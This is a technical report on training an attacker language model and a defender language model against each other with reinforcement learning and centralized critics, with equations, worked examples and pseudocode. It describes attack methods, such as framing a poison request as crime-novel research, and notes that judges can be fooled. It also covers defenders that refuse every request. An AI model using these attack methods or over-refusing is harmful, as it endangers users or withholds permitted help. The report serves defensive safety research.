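# Centralized Critics for Training Attacker and Defender Language Models Against Each Other

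## Background: two language models trained against each other

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trial and reward. A centralized critic estimates how much reward is still to come from a given point, using information from every model in training, and developers discard it when training ends. This report covers its use with two language models that have opposed aims. The attacker writes inputs that cause failures, and the defender should answer those inputs safely and usefully. Researchers developed centralized critics mostly for agents that cooperate, and most people who train attackers and defenders against each other use no critic at all, so there is little direct evidence about using a centralized critic in this setting.

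### One episode

An episode starts when the training program gives the attacker a goal z, such as obtaining instructions for making a poison. The attacker writes a message x meant to extract them, perhaps by presenting the request as research for a crime novel. The defender sees x but not z, and writes a reply y. A judge, typically another language model with a scoring guide, reads the reply and returns a score R from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The attacker's reward is R and the defender's is 1 − R. After a batch of episodes, the training program adjusts the weights of one or both models and starts the next batch.

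Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a very similar system at Microsoft, described in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their attacker received an objective and a system prompt (standing instructions) describing a style of attack, and their defender received only the attacker's message. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acted as judge. Its scoring guide multiplied the scores for several criteria, so the attacker earned little reward unless the reply was on topic and also harmful or detailed.

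A defender whose only reward was 1 − R could win every episode by refusing every request. To prevent this, Bullwinkel and colleagues mixed in ordinary requests and rewarded the defender for helpful answers to them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also rewrote innocent requests to look suspicious and was rewarded whenever the defender refused one.

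### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

A defender trained on a fixed set of a few thousand attacks can learn that set without learning much about attacks in general, although this takes less compute than training it against an attacker that is also learning. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

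Liu and colleagues saw the same thing during training. A defender trained only on a static set of attacks soon looked almost perfect on that set. On the adversarial prompts of WildJailbreak, a public collection, it still gave harmful answers 51% of the time, compared with 27% for a model of the same size trained against a changing attacker. A single model played both roles in their experiment, so this is not a clean test of two separate models. When they instead froze the defender and trained only the attacker, the attacker came to rely on one tactic that worked, using it in 86.3% of its attacks. No tactic exceeded 30% when both sides learned.

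However, *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the defender was harder to break when the attacker stayed frozen than when both models were trained. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against the defender trained with a frozen attacker and 19.8% of the time against the one trained with the full method. But the first defender was also noticeably less useful. It complied with 81% of harmless requests on one test, compared with 94.5% for the other, and was worse at general instruction-following. A frozen attacker can still write new messages, so it is a tougher opponent than a fixed list of attacks. On this evidence, training the attacker may do more for the balance between safety and usefulness than for resistance to attack.

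As the attacker's attacks change, the defender can lose its resistance to older ones. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this adversarial forgetting in *DACE*. They measure it by replaying attacks that once succeeded and checking whether the current defender does worse on them than the earlier defender did. Their remedy reintroduces stored attacks, so the archive is still useful even when it is not sufficient on its own.

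### From scores to updates

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy, a rule that gives probabilities to possible outputs. Policy-gradient methods sample some outputs, compare how well they did, and shift the weights so that the better ones become more likely and the worse ones less likely. For the defender:

$$\nabla_\theta J \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

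Here θ is the defender's weights, J is its average reward, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y. The gradient of log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. The advantage, A, is a number that determines how far to move them and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The attacker's formula is the same, with its goal z as the input and its message x as the output.

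The return is the total reward from some point to the end of the episode, which in the one-turn game is just the single score. Using the return itself in place of A would make the updates very noisy. Suppose that eight of every nine replies to some message earn the defender 1 and the ninth, a harmful one, earns 0.1. All these rewards are positive, so each update makes the sampled reply more likely, even if it is the harmful one. The larger updates for safe replies outweigh the smaller ones for harmful replies only over many samples. Subtracting the average reward, 0.9, gives the safe replies an advantage of +0.1 and the harmful one −0.8, so sampling the harmful reply immediately makes it much less likely.

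The number subtracted is called the baseline. It reduces noise without introducing bias, as long as it does not depend on the output being scored. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, subtracting the same number from every output's score does not change the average update.

Nobody knows the true average in advance, so actor-critic methods learn to estimate it. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second function, V, that takes the situation before the output and predicts the return. It is trained to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the return that follows. The critic can also predict the return partway through a reply, which matters for language models because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the judge scores only the finished reply. An estimate of the advantage can then use the critic's prediction at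 a later token in place of the rewards after that token. This substitution, called bootstrapping, usually reduces noise further, but it lets the critic's errors into the update.

The arithmetic also explains why a defender eventually stops learning from a fixed list of attacks. Once every reply to a familiar attack earns 1, the baseline is also 1 and the advantage is zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the average score of a group of sampled outputs as their baseline. When all the scores in a group are the same, they set the advantage to zero, so the group contributes no gradient.

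Most work in this area builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which is designed to allow several update steps on the same batch of samples without ruining the policy. PPO tracks the ratio between an output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and clips the objective to remove the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Changes in the ratio that make the objective worse still count in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, the version with the 0.8 to 1.2 band averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0. The version with no restraint on policy changes averaged −0.39, mainly because it failed badly on one task.

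### The game and its equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. The basic attacker-defender game is effectively zero-sum because its two rewards, R and 1 − R, always add up to 1, and subtracting a half from each makes the sum zero without changing what either player should do. In a general-sum game, the rewards need not cancel, and real training set-ups tend to be of this kind. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender a helpfulness reward that takes nothing away from the attacker's reward. Yu and colleagues start with a zero-sum game and state that it becomes general-sum once they add two rewards for the attacker alone, one for correct formatting and one for trying strategies it has seldom used.

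The attacker-defender game is sequential, unlike rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once and each has to guess the other's move. The defender reads the attacker's message x before it answers, so its policy specifies a reply, or a probability distribution over replies, for every possible message, including messages the current attacker never sends.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at such an equilibrium of their zero-sum game is safe against any message. They treat a reply as unsafe if it scores below zero, and they assume that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium reward cannot be negative. If some message would bring the defender's reward below zero, the attacker would gain by switching to that message, so the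 pair would not be at equilibrium.

Wen and colleagues object that this guarantee holds only in expectation. A defender could answer a message that the attacker never sends with mostly excellent replies and an occasional harmful one, and still satisfy the guarantee on average. They instead require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds as well as possible to every possible message x. If a safe fallback always exists, every reply that such a defender gives with nonzero probability is safe. This stricter condition also seems to suit general-sum versions of the game better. In those versions, an attacker rewarded for novelty might avoid a damaging message because it is too familiar, so we can no longer argue that the attacker would switch to any message that does more damage. The stricter condition applies to the defender's response to each message, so it does not depend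 on the attacker's reward.

Both theorems describe an equilibrium that no one claims to have reached. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models, and they approximate it by updating one model while the other stays fixed, then swapping. "Safe" in these proofs means safe according to the judge, so if the judge fails to recognize some kind of unsafe output, a defender that produces it would still count as safe.

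### What each model cannot see

Neither model sees the whole game, a condition known as partial observability. What is missing differs by side:

- The defender does not see the goal z, the attacker's system prompt or the attacker's private reasoning.
- The attacker does not see the defender's system prompt or its private reasoning, and in the one-turn game it must commit to x before it sees any reply.

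Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer. In Liu and colleagues' game, each side plans this way, and its opponent receives only the final answer. When an attack runs over several turns, each model accumulates a history. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' setup, the attacker conditions each new message on its instructions, its objective and the whole exchange so far, while the defender has only the exchange.

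A question about how to open a locked car without the key may come from a thief or from someone who left their keys on the back seat. If the wording is identical, the defender has to treat both the same way, so the best it can do is choose a reply that works well on average over the possible goals behind x. The judge, however, may score the reply against the actual goal. Part of the variation in the defender's reward then comes from a goal it never observes, so that variation looks random to the defender.

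### Extra information in training, none in use

During training, a single developer usually controls both models and can record everything, including their goals, system prompts and private reasoning. Centralized training with decentralized execution means using such information while the models learn and withholding it when they act. The critic is a convenient place to use this information. In the formula above, the critic influences only A, which is a number, and the probability π(y | x) still depends on x alone. Removing the critic after training therefore doesn't change how the defender runs. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the critic is needed only to train the actors and can be discarded afterwards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the condition that the policies themselves must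 not rely on the central information.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls centralized training for decentralized execution "a design principle" and lists quite different algorithms under it. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, says that, to his knowledge, no one has formally defined it. He traces the idea to theories of team decision-making from the 1950s, in which a planner works out a solution for the whole team and then gives each member a part. Full central control, where one policy picks every agent's action, makes little sense for opponents. The two models can always learn entirely separately, but then each faces a problem that changes whenever the other updates, which researchers call non-stationarity. A critic that also receives the other side's information may reduce this problem, which Amato gives as one of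 the basic reasons for using such a critic.

Amato also notes that the approach fits cooperation most naturally, and that its use between competitors depends on what information can be assumed to be available. That assumption is easy to meet when the attacker and defender are in the same laboratory. However, Amato's formal results and those of Lyu and colleagues concern teams in which every agent receives the same reward, whereas an attacker and a defender are rewarded for opposite outcomes in the same reply.

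## What a centralized critic computes for two opposed models

When every agent receives the same reward, one value describes how well the whole team is doing. An attacker and a defender receive different rewards, so each needs its own value. After a clever message from the attacker, for example, the attacker's expected reward can be high while the defender's is low. Below, G_i is the return that model i receives, and V_i is the critic's estimate of that return.

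### What the critic receives

Lyu and colleagues give formal definitions of the main kinds of centralized critic for teams. With a separate return for each model, they become:

$$V_i(s)=\mathbb{E}[G_i \mid s],\quad V_i(h)=\mathbb{E}[G_i \mid h],\quad V_i(h,s)=\mathbb{E}[G_i \mid h,s],\quad Q_i(s,a_A,a_D)=\mathbb{E}[G_i \mid s,a_A,a_D]$$

The average in each case runs over everything that the current attacker and defender might write from that point on.

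| Form | What the critic receives |
|---|---|
| V(s), state | The facts of the episode at that moment, including facts hidden from one or both models |
| V(h), joint history | Everything that each model has read and written so far |
| V(h, s), history and state | Both of the above |
| Q(s, a_A, a_D), state and both actions | The state, plus the output that each model has just chosen |

The attacker's history already contains the goal z, because z is in its prompt. The state adds information to the joint history only when a relevant fact, such as the judge's scoring guide, is hidden from both models. A critic that receives the state without the histories can bias the updates.

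In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one critic, V(h), on the joint history h of all the cooperating language models. The critic can also take global information as input. The paper treats a whole response as a single action, since rewards for language tasks usually apply to complete responses.

In the one-turn game, there are three points at which a critic could make a prediction. Before the attacker writes, the critic knows only the goal, so its estimate is V(z). Once the attacker has written its message, the estimate is V(z, x). After the defender has replied, nothing remains to predict except the judge's score, so a critic of the form Q(z, x, y) would simply learn to imitate the judge. Averaging that score over the replies that the current defender might give produces the middle value:

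$$V(z,x)=\sum_{y}\pi_D(y\mid x)\,R(z,x,y)$$

From here on, V without a subscript is the attacker's value, which is the expected judge's score.

### Critics that score outputs: MADDPG and COMA

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), which gives each agent its own critic, Q_i. Each critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents but learns only from its own agent's rewards, so the agents can have conflicting rewards.

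The training program stores past steps in a replay buffer, a memory of observations, actions and rewards from earlier episodes. It trains each critic towards this target:

$$r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'(\mathbf{o}',a_1',\dots,a_N')$$

Here r_i is the agent's reward for the step, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The next observations are **o**′, and the next actions a′ come from slightly delayed copies of all the agents' policies. Q′ is a delayed copy of the critic. Each actor then changes its own action in the direction that raises its critic's score, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. This step requires actions that can vary smoothly, such as the force on a joint, and words cannot vary that way. Lowe and colleagues also give a version that carries over to text, for policies that assign probabilities to actions. In this version, Q_i replaces the advantage in the policy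 gradient.

Their main argument for a centralized critic is that it deals with non-stationarity. Once a critic is given every agent's action, the probabilities of what happens next no longer depend on the agents' policies. In the one-turn game, for example, the judge's score for a given z, x and y stays the same however much either model changes. But V(z, x) changes whenever the defender is updated, because it averages over the defender's replies.

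MADDPG is one of the few original methods with results from competitive games. Lowe and colleagues compared it with DDPG, in which each agent's critic receives only that agent's own observation and action. In one game, two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target, and an adversary has to work it out by watching them. Against DDPG agents, the adversary reached the target 59.0% of the time with a centralized critic, compared with 38.6% without one. Against MADDPG agents, it succeeded 39.2% of the time with a centralized critic and 16.4% without one.

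A second game is closer to language. Alice sends Bob one of two possible messages using a shared key, and Eve tries to read it without the key. When all three used DDPG, Bob recovered the message 92.7% of the time and Eve 67.6%. When Alice and Bob had centralized critics and Eve did not, Bob's success rate rose to 96.8% and Eve's fell to 44.4%, no better than guessing. When only Eve had a centralized critic, her success rate did not improve (64.3%), but Bob's dropped to 65.3%.

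The results for a chasing game were also mixed. Giving the predators centralized critics (MADDPG) raised their catches of DDPG prey from 9.4 to 16.1 per episode. Giving the prey a centralized critic too reduced that to 11.0. But against DDPG predators, prey with a centralized critic were caught slightly more often than DDPG prey, 10.3 times instead of 9.4.

These comparisons are useful because the two methods differ mainly in the critic's input. However, the policies were networks with only two layers of 64 or 128 units. Each game also had a team on one side, so some of the gain may have come from better cooperation within the team. Lowe and colleagues also warn that an agent in a competitive game can overfit to its current opponent. Their remedy doesn't involve the critic; they trained several policies for each agent and picked one at random for each episode. Amato writes that MADDPG is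 no longer widely used, though many later methods have adopted its centralized critic.

COMA, or counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, also uses a critic of the Q form but adds a different baseline. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, designed it for teams. When a team wins, a shared reward does not show which agent deserves the credit. COMA compares the action that an agent took with the other actions it might have taken, while holding its teammates' actions fixed:

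$$A_i = Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q(s,a_i',a_{-i})$$

The term a_{-i} stands for the other agents' actions. The sum is the average score over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each one. The sum does not depend on the action the agent took, so subtracting it does not change the average update.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, in which each unit could see only its surroundings. With five marines on each side, COMA won 81% of battles. A version that kept the central Q but subtracted an ordinary V as its baseline won 71%, one with only a central V won 67%, and two versions with decentralized critics won 63% and 58%. With three marines on each side, COMA won 87% and the other centralized versions won 83%, a difference within the margin of error.

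In the one-turn game, COMA gives the defender the same baseline as a V critic, because averaging the judge's score over the defender's alternative replies to the same message gives V(z, x). A language model has too many possible replies to list, but Foerster and colleagues note that a sample of them is enough to estimate the average.

COMA's formula doesn't work for the attacker because it assumes that all the agents act at once, whereas the defender writes y in answer to x. The formula holds y fixed while swapping in other messages, so it could pair a reply about poisons with a question about locks. If the judge scores only the reply, every alternative message gets the same score R. The baseline then equals R, and the attacker's advantage is zero whatever it writes. If the judge also considers the message, the advantage can be nonzero, but the baseline still depends on x through the reply,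 which violates the condition for an unbiased update. A sensible comparison needs a new reply from the defender to each alternative message. The average score over all those messages and replies is V(z).

### A critic that scores the situation: MAPPO

MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) is simpler. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) gave ordinary PPO's value function V information that the actors do not receive. They call the version without this information IPPO (independent PPO).

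On StarCraft, critics performed badly when all the agents' observations were joined into one long input, especially with many agents. The game's own summary of the global state worked better, but it left out details about individual agents and fell short on harder maps. The best inputs combined the global state with the relevant agent's observation. For an attack episode, this suggests giving the critic the shared facts and each model's own context, without including the same transcript twice.

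The benefit of the extra information varied a lot. MAPPO and IPPO performed about equally well on most StarCraft maps, but on one of the largest, with 27 units against 30, MAPPO won 93.8% of battles with its best input and IPPO won 69.5%. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic also received the player's own cards, which resembles giving the defender's critic the hidden goal z. The extra information made no real difference with two players, where MAPPO averaged 23.89 points out of 25 and IPPO averaged 24.00, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75.

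These results are not a strong reason to expect a large gain for an attacker and a defender, because that game has only two players and the results all come from cooperative games. Yu, Velu and colleagues leave competitive games to future work. Still, MAPPO is the easiest of the three methods to adapt to language models, because its value function V does not need to score every possible output.

### Each model's advantage in the one-turn game

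With a V critic, an output's advantage is the reward that it earns immediately, plus the change in value between the point before the output and the point after it. The attacker earns nothing until the judge scores the reply, so its advantage is the change in value alone:

$$A_A = V(z,x)-V(z)$$

The defender's reply ends the episode, so no later value remains. Its advantage is its reward minus the value it had when it received the message:

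$$A_D=(1-R)-V_D(z,x)$$

In the zero-sum game, V_D(z, x) is 1 − V(z, x), so the defender's advantage is also V(z, x) − R. V(z, x) therefore appears in both advantage formulas, as the value at the end of the attacker's turn and at the start of the defender's.

Suppose the attacker has two possible messages, x₁ and x₂, and picks each half the time. The first gets a harmful reply 10% of the time and the second 50%. The judge scores a harmful reply 1 and a safe one 0. Then V(z, x₁) is 0.1, V(z, x₂) is 0.5, and V(z) is their average, 0.3. The advantage of x₂ is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, and the advantage of x₁ is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

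Without V(z, x), the training program would have to estimate the advantage from the actual score, as R − V(z). This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Half of the time, x₂ gets a safe reply, and the attacker receives −0.3 even though it chose its better message. Averaging over 25 replies to x₂ would still leave a standard error of 0.1, half the true advantage.

To see what this does to training, let one adjustable number, w, control the attacker's choice, so that raising w makes x₂ more likely. If w is the log-odds of x₂, the gradient of the log-probability is +½ for x₂ and −½ for x₁. Multiplying by the advantage gives the update to w:

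| Message and result | Probability | Update using the actual score | Update using an exact critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, safe reply | 45% | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| x₁, harmful reply | 5% | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| x₂, safe reply | 25% | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| x₂, harmful reply | 25% | +0.35 | +0.10 |

Both columns average +0.10, but 30% of the updates that use the actual score push the attacker towards its worse message, while none of those that use the exact critic do. The last column is constant only when the attacker chooses between two equally likely messages. With more messages, the attacker's own sampling would still cause some noise, but the defender's sampling would not.

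The variance of the score shows where the noise comes from. A score that is 1 with probability 0.3 has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The attacker's choice of message accounts for 0.04 of this, since the two values lie 0.2 above and below their average. The remaining 0.17 comes from the defender's sampling. It is the average of 0.09, the variance after x₁, and 0.25, the variance after x₂. The surprise in the score splits in the same way:

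$$R-V(z)=\big[V(z,x)-V(z)\big]+\big[R-V(z,x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the attacker's advantage, and the second is the defender's with its sign reversed. An exact critic removes the 0.17 from the attacker's signal and leaves it in the defender's. It should stay there because the defender has to learn from the differences among its own replies.

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version for teams. The advantage of a joint action is the sum of the agents' individual advantages, taken one agent at a time, and the variance adds up in the same way. The agents in the paper act simultaneously, but the decomposition also holds when the defender reads the attacker's message before replying.

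Researchers disagree about whether centralized critics reduce noise, and the answer depends on the form of the critic. Lowe and colleagues argue that they do, because a critic that receives the other agents' actions can account for variation that would otherwise be unexplained. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reply that this makes the critic easier to train but not the actor. If the critic scores both actions, the other agent's sampled action directly affects the actor's update. They prove that, when the critics have learned their values exactly, centralized and decentralized critics give the same average update, but the centralized critic's updates have higher variance.

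The one-turn game supports their point. An exact Q(z, x, y) equals the judge's score, so using it to train the attacker would leave in all of the 0.17. V(z, x) reduces the noise because it averages over the defender's replies. The critic must also make its prediction after the attacker's message and before the defender's reply. Liu, Chen and colleagues compare the value at the start of one round with the value at the start of the next, which makes sense for models that respond in parallel and share a reward. In the one-turn attack game, that comparison would give the attacker R − V(z), which includes all of the defender's noise.

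The attacker knows both z and x, so a critic restricted to the attacker's information could compute V(z, x) and give the same saving in the one-turn game. A centralized critic helps the attacker when something the attacker can't see varies, such as the defender's system prompt. If half the episodes use a strict prompt and half a lenient one, a critic that receives the prompt can avoid crediting the attacker for facing an easier defender.

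The defender has more to gain from a critic that sees z, because the defender never sees z itself. Suppose the same question about opening a locked car comes equally often from thieves and from owners, and the defender's average reward is 0.4 with thieves and 0.8 with owners. A critic that receives only the question would predict 0.6 for both, which is 0.2 too high for thieves and 0.2 too low for owners, and this error would enter each update. Giving the critic z removes the error without revealing the goal to the defender.

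### The same value as baseline and as bootstrap

These savings assume an exact critic. The effect of an error depends on which term of the formula contains it. In the attacker's advantage, V(z) is a baseline, while V(z, x) is a bootstrap because it replaces the score that the defender's reply received.

Suppose first that the critic gets only the baseline wrong, estimating V(z) as 0.5 instead of 0.3. The advantages become −0.4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the corresponding updates to w are +0.2 and 0. Both updates are wrong, but their average is still +0.1, so the error adds noise without changing where training leads.

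Suppose that V(z) is right but the critic underestimates the better message, putting V(z, x₂) at 0.05 instead of 0.5. This could easily happen if x₂ uses a tactic that the critic has rarely met. The advantage of x₂ becomes −0.25 and that of x₁ is still −0.2, so the updates are −0.125 and +0.1. Their average is −0.0125, and the attacker gradually abandons the message that works five times as often. Collecting more episodes would reduce the noise in the average but wouldn't correct its sign. In this example, the average update is a quarter of the difference V(z, x₂) − V(z, x₁), so it changes sign if the critic ranks the two messages in the wrong order, but is unaffected by an error that raises both estimates equally.

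Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced a standard way to choose how far to trust the critic. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, starts from the surprise at each step, which is the reward plus the critic's next estimate minus its current one. It then adds up the surprises from the current step onwards, shrinking each later one by another factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1. With no discount on later rewards, and with each message counted as one step, the attacker's estimate is:

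$$\hat A_A=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\hat V(z,x)-\hat V(z)$$

The hats mark estimates. When λ is 1, the critic's post-message value cancels out, leaving only the actual score and the baseline. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues show that this version is unbiased however inaccurate the critic is. When λ is 0, the attacker's training relies entirely on the critic's evaluation of its message.

Intermediate values of λ reduce noise but risk bias, because both effects come from the weight 1 − λ on V(z, x). With an exact critic, the defender's sampling contributes λ² × 0.17 to the variance of the attacker's signal, or about 0.04 at λ = 0.5. With the faulty critic above, the same setting blends the critic's estimate of 0.05 for x₂ with the true average of 0.5, giving 0.275. This puts x₂ back ahead of x₁, but the average update is less than half its proper size.

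The effect of λ depends on what counts as a step. At λ = 0.95, with whole messages as steps, the attacker's signal keeps about 90% of the defender's noise, so the critic removes little of it. But if the critic also makes a prediction at each token of a 200-token reply, the weight shrinks by 5% at each token, reaching 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, by the end. The attacker's signal then depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions during the reply.

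In the one-turn game, a bad critic makes the defender's training noisier but doesn't bias it, provided the defender's whole reply counts as one step. The critic's value at (z, x) is then only a baseline for the judge's actual score. In a longer attack, the defender's reply leads to another message from the attacker, so an estimate that uses the critic's value after the reply can be biased as well. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that setting λ to 1 does not remove the bootstrap if the recorded segment stops before the episode ends. A program that cuts a ten-turn attack after five turns still has to use the critic's estimate for the remaining five.

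### One critic or two

In the zero-sum game, one critic is enough because the defender's value is 1 minus the attacker's at any point before the judge's score. The program can train that critic to predict R, then subtract the prediction from 1 to get the defender's value. This saves the memory and compute that a second critic would need.

Flipping the defender's values no longer gives the attacker's values when either model has a reward or penalty of its own. Suppose that the defender also earns a helpfulness reward, and that x₂ combines a harmful request with an innocent one. The defender's replies to x₂ earn an average of 0.5 for helping with the innocent part, and its replies to x₁ earn nothing extra. The defender's value is then 0.9 after x₁ and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 after x₂. Flipping these numbers gives the attacker 0.1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the attacker would learn to prefer x₁, although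 x₂ still succeeds five times as often. The critic's values are correct for the defender, but they include a helpfulness reward that is not part of the attacker's objective.

A novelty bonus causes the same problem in the other direction. If the attacker earns an extra 0.5 for x₁ because it has rarely used it, the attacker's values are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Subtracting the first from 1 gives the defender a value of 0.4 after x₁, when its true value is 0.9. In the one-turn game, this error only makes the baseline worse. In a longer attack, where the defender's updates may bootstrap from such values, it would teach the defender to avoid replies that lead the attacker to try something new, even when the new attack is harmless.

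Many training programs also subtract a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty from each model's reward when that model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. A flipped critic would count the defender's penalty as a gain for the attacker, which would then learn to provoke unusual wording as well as harmful replies.

All three cases follow from one equation. Let B be the expected total of these extra rewards, minus any penalties, for both models from a given point onwards. Then:

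$$V_D = 1-V_A+B$$

The sign flip leaves out B. This is harmless if B is constant, because a constant cancels when one value is subtracted from another. But helpfulness rewards, novelty bonuses and KL penalties all depend on what the models write, so B varies between messages.

One alternative is a single network with two heads, which are small output layers on top of a shared body. One head predicts the attacker's return and the other predicts the defender's, so the two rewards don't have to sum to zero. This takes little more compute than one critic, and both heads can use the same learned representation of the conversation. But training one head also changes the shared body, which can make the other head's predictions worse.

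Two separate critics avoid that interference but require more compute, especially if each one is a large language model. MADDPG learns a separate critic for each agent, and *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes MAPPO as doing the same in competitive and mixed games. COMA can use one critic for all its agents because they share a reward.

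A centralized critic can also keep the sign flip for only the zero-sum part of the game. Because expected rewards add up, one output can predict the judge's harm score while others predict each model's bonuses and penalties. The attacker's value is the predicted score, adjusted for its own bonuses and penalties, and the defender's is 1 minus the predicted score, adjusted for its own. Data from both models then help train the harm prediction, and the defender's rewards for being helpful no longer change the attacker's estimate.

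## Building the critic and updating the two models separately

CoLLM-CC, the algorithm that Liu, Chen and colleagues built for cooperating language models, handles most of the practical problems of attaching a centralized critic to language models. Much of it works unchanged for an attacker and a defender. Most of the necessary changes arise because their rewards are opposed and the defender writes after the attacker.

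### The CoLLM-CC algorithm

In one task that Liu, Chen and colleagues used, two models write a program together. One writes a helper function while the other writes the main function, and neither sees the other's code. A scoring program joins the two pieces, tests the result and gives both models the same reward. If the code fails, both models receive the test results and try once more.

The algorithm treats each response as one action, so it needs the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The training program computes the token probabilities in a single pass by feeding the finished response back through the model, a technique called teacher forcing. CoLLM-CC does this just after a model writes a response and again at each update, because the update depends on how much the response's probability has changed since the model wrote it.

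The critic is also a language model, with a value head that outputs one number in place of token probabilities. In the coding task, the critic was the same 3-billion-parameter model as the one that wrote the helper function. It receives the joint history h, the turn number and the last reward. After each round, the program computes the surprise:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(h')-V(h)$$

Here h′ is the joint history after the round. The critic's update reduces the square of δ. Each model's update multiplies δ by the gradient of the log-probability of that model's own response, so all the models receive the same δ. This works because they share a reward. An attacker and a defender need the following changes:

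| Part of the algorithm | CoLLM-CC | Attacker and defender |
|---|---|---|
| Order of writing | All models write at once | The defender answers the attacker |
| Reward | One, shared | One for each model |
| Critic's output | One value | One value for each model, unless the game is exactly zero-sum |
| When the critic predicts | Once per round | Before every message |
| Advantage | The same for every model | Separate for each model |
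| Penalty for drifting from the original model | None in the published equations | One for each model, measured from its own starting point |

The last change isn't specific to adversarial training, but it matters here because an attacker that drifts too far may write gibberish that happens to fool the judge, and a defender that drifts too far may lose abilities that the judge doesn't measure.

### One training step for an attacker and a defender

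The pseudocode below runs a K-round attack, and the judge scores the conversation once at the end. It numbers the messages from 0, so the attacker writes the even-numbered messages and the defender writes the odd-numbered ones. V_i(b) is model i's value just before message b.

```
repeat until training ends:

  # 1. Sample episodes
  for each episode in the batch:
      draw a goal z and a system prompt for each model
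      for each round:
          attacker reads z, its system prompt and the conversation, writes x
          defender reads its system prompt and the conversation, writes y
      store all text, and each message's log-probability
          under the model that wrote it

  # 2. Judge them
      R = judge's score
      attacker's final reward = R
      defender's final reward = 1 - R + any helpfulness reward

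  # 3. Assemble the critic's input and read the values
      input = z, system prompts, scoring guide, then messages in order
      for b = 0 to 2K-1:
          V_A(b), V_D(b) = critic(input up to the start of message b)
      V_A(2K) = V_D(2K) = 0

  # 4. Compute advantages and targets, then hold them fixed
      for each model i, for b = 2K-1 down to 0:
          surprise = r_i(b) + V_i(b+1) - V_i(b)
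          A_i(b)   = surprise + lambda * A_i(b+1)    # A_i(2K) = 0
          target_i(b) = A_i(b) + V_i(b)

  # 5. Update the critic
  move V_A(b) and V_D(b) towards their targets, for every b

  # 6. Update the attacker
  PPO step on the attacker's own tokens, using A_A(b) for even b,
      with the attacker's KL reference, learning rate and clipping

  # 7. Update the defender
  PPO step on the defender's own tokens, using A_D(b) for odd b,
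      with the defender's KL reference, learning rate and clipping
```

Both of the critic's outputs are trained on every message, whichever model wrote it. But an actor's update uses only half of the resulting advantages, those for its own messages, because those are the only messages it can change.

*Tiny Refinements Elicit Resilience* (2024) describes a similar loop for a system much closer to attack and defence. One small model writes prompts meant to draw toxic text from a frozen target model. A second model, the sentinel, adds fewer than 30 tokens to each prompt to make the target's response safe. The program generates and scores text, computes log-probabilities and values, and only then updates the weights. However, the attacker's reward comes from the target's response to the prompt without the sentinel's addition, so the attacker never learns to get past the sentinel. In the loop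 above, each model trains against the other.

### What goes into the critic's input

The critic can receive the goal z, both system prompts, the judge's scoring guide, and everything either model has written so far, including private reasoning. Like any baseline, it must not receive anything that depends on the message it is helping to score. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives this rule for training a single language model. It allows a fixed reference answer but not later tokens, the actual reward or feedback on the current response.

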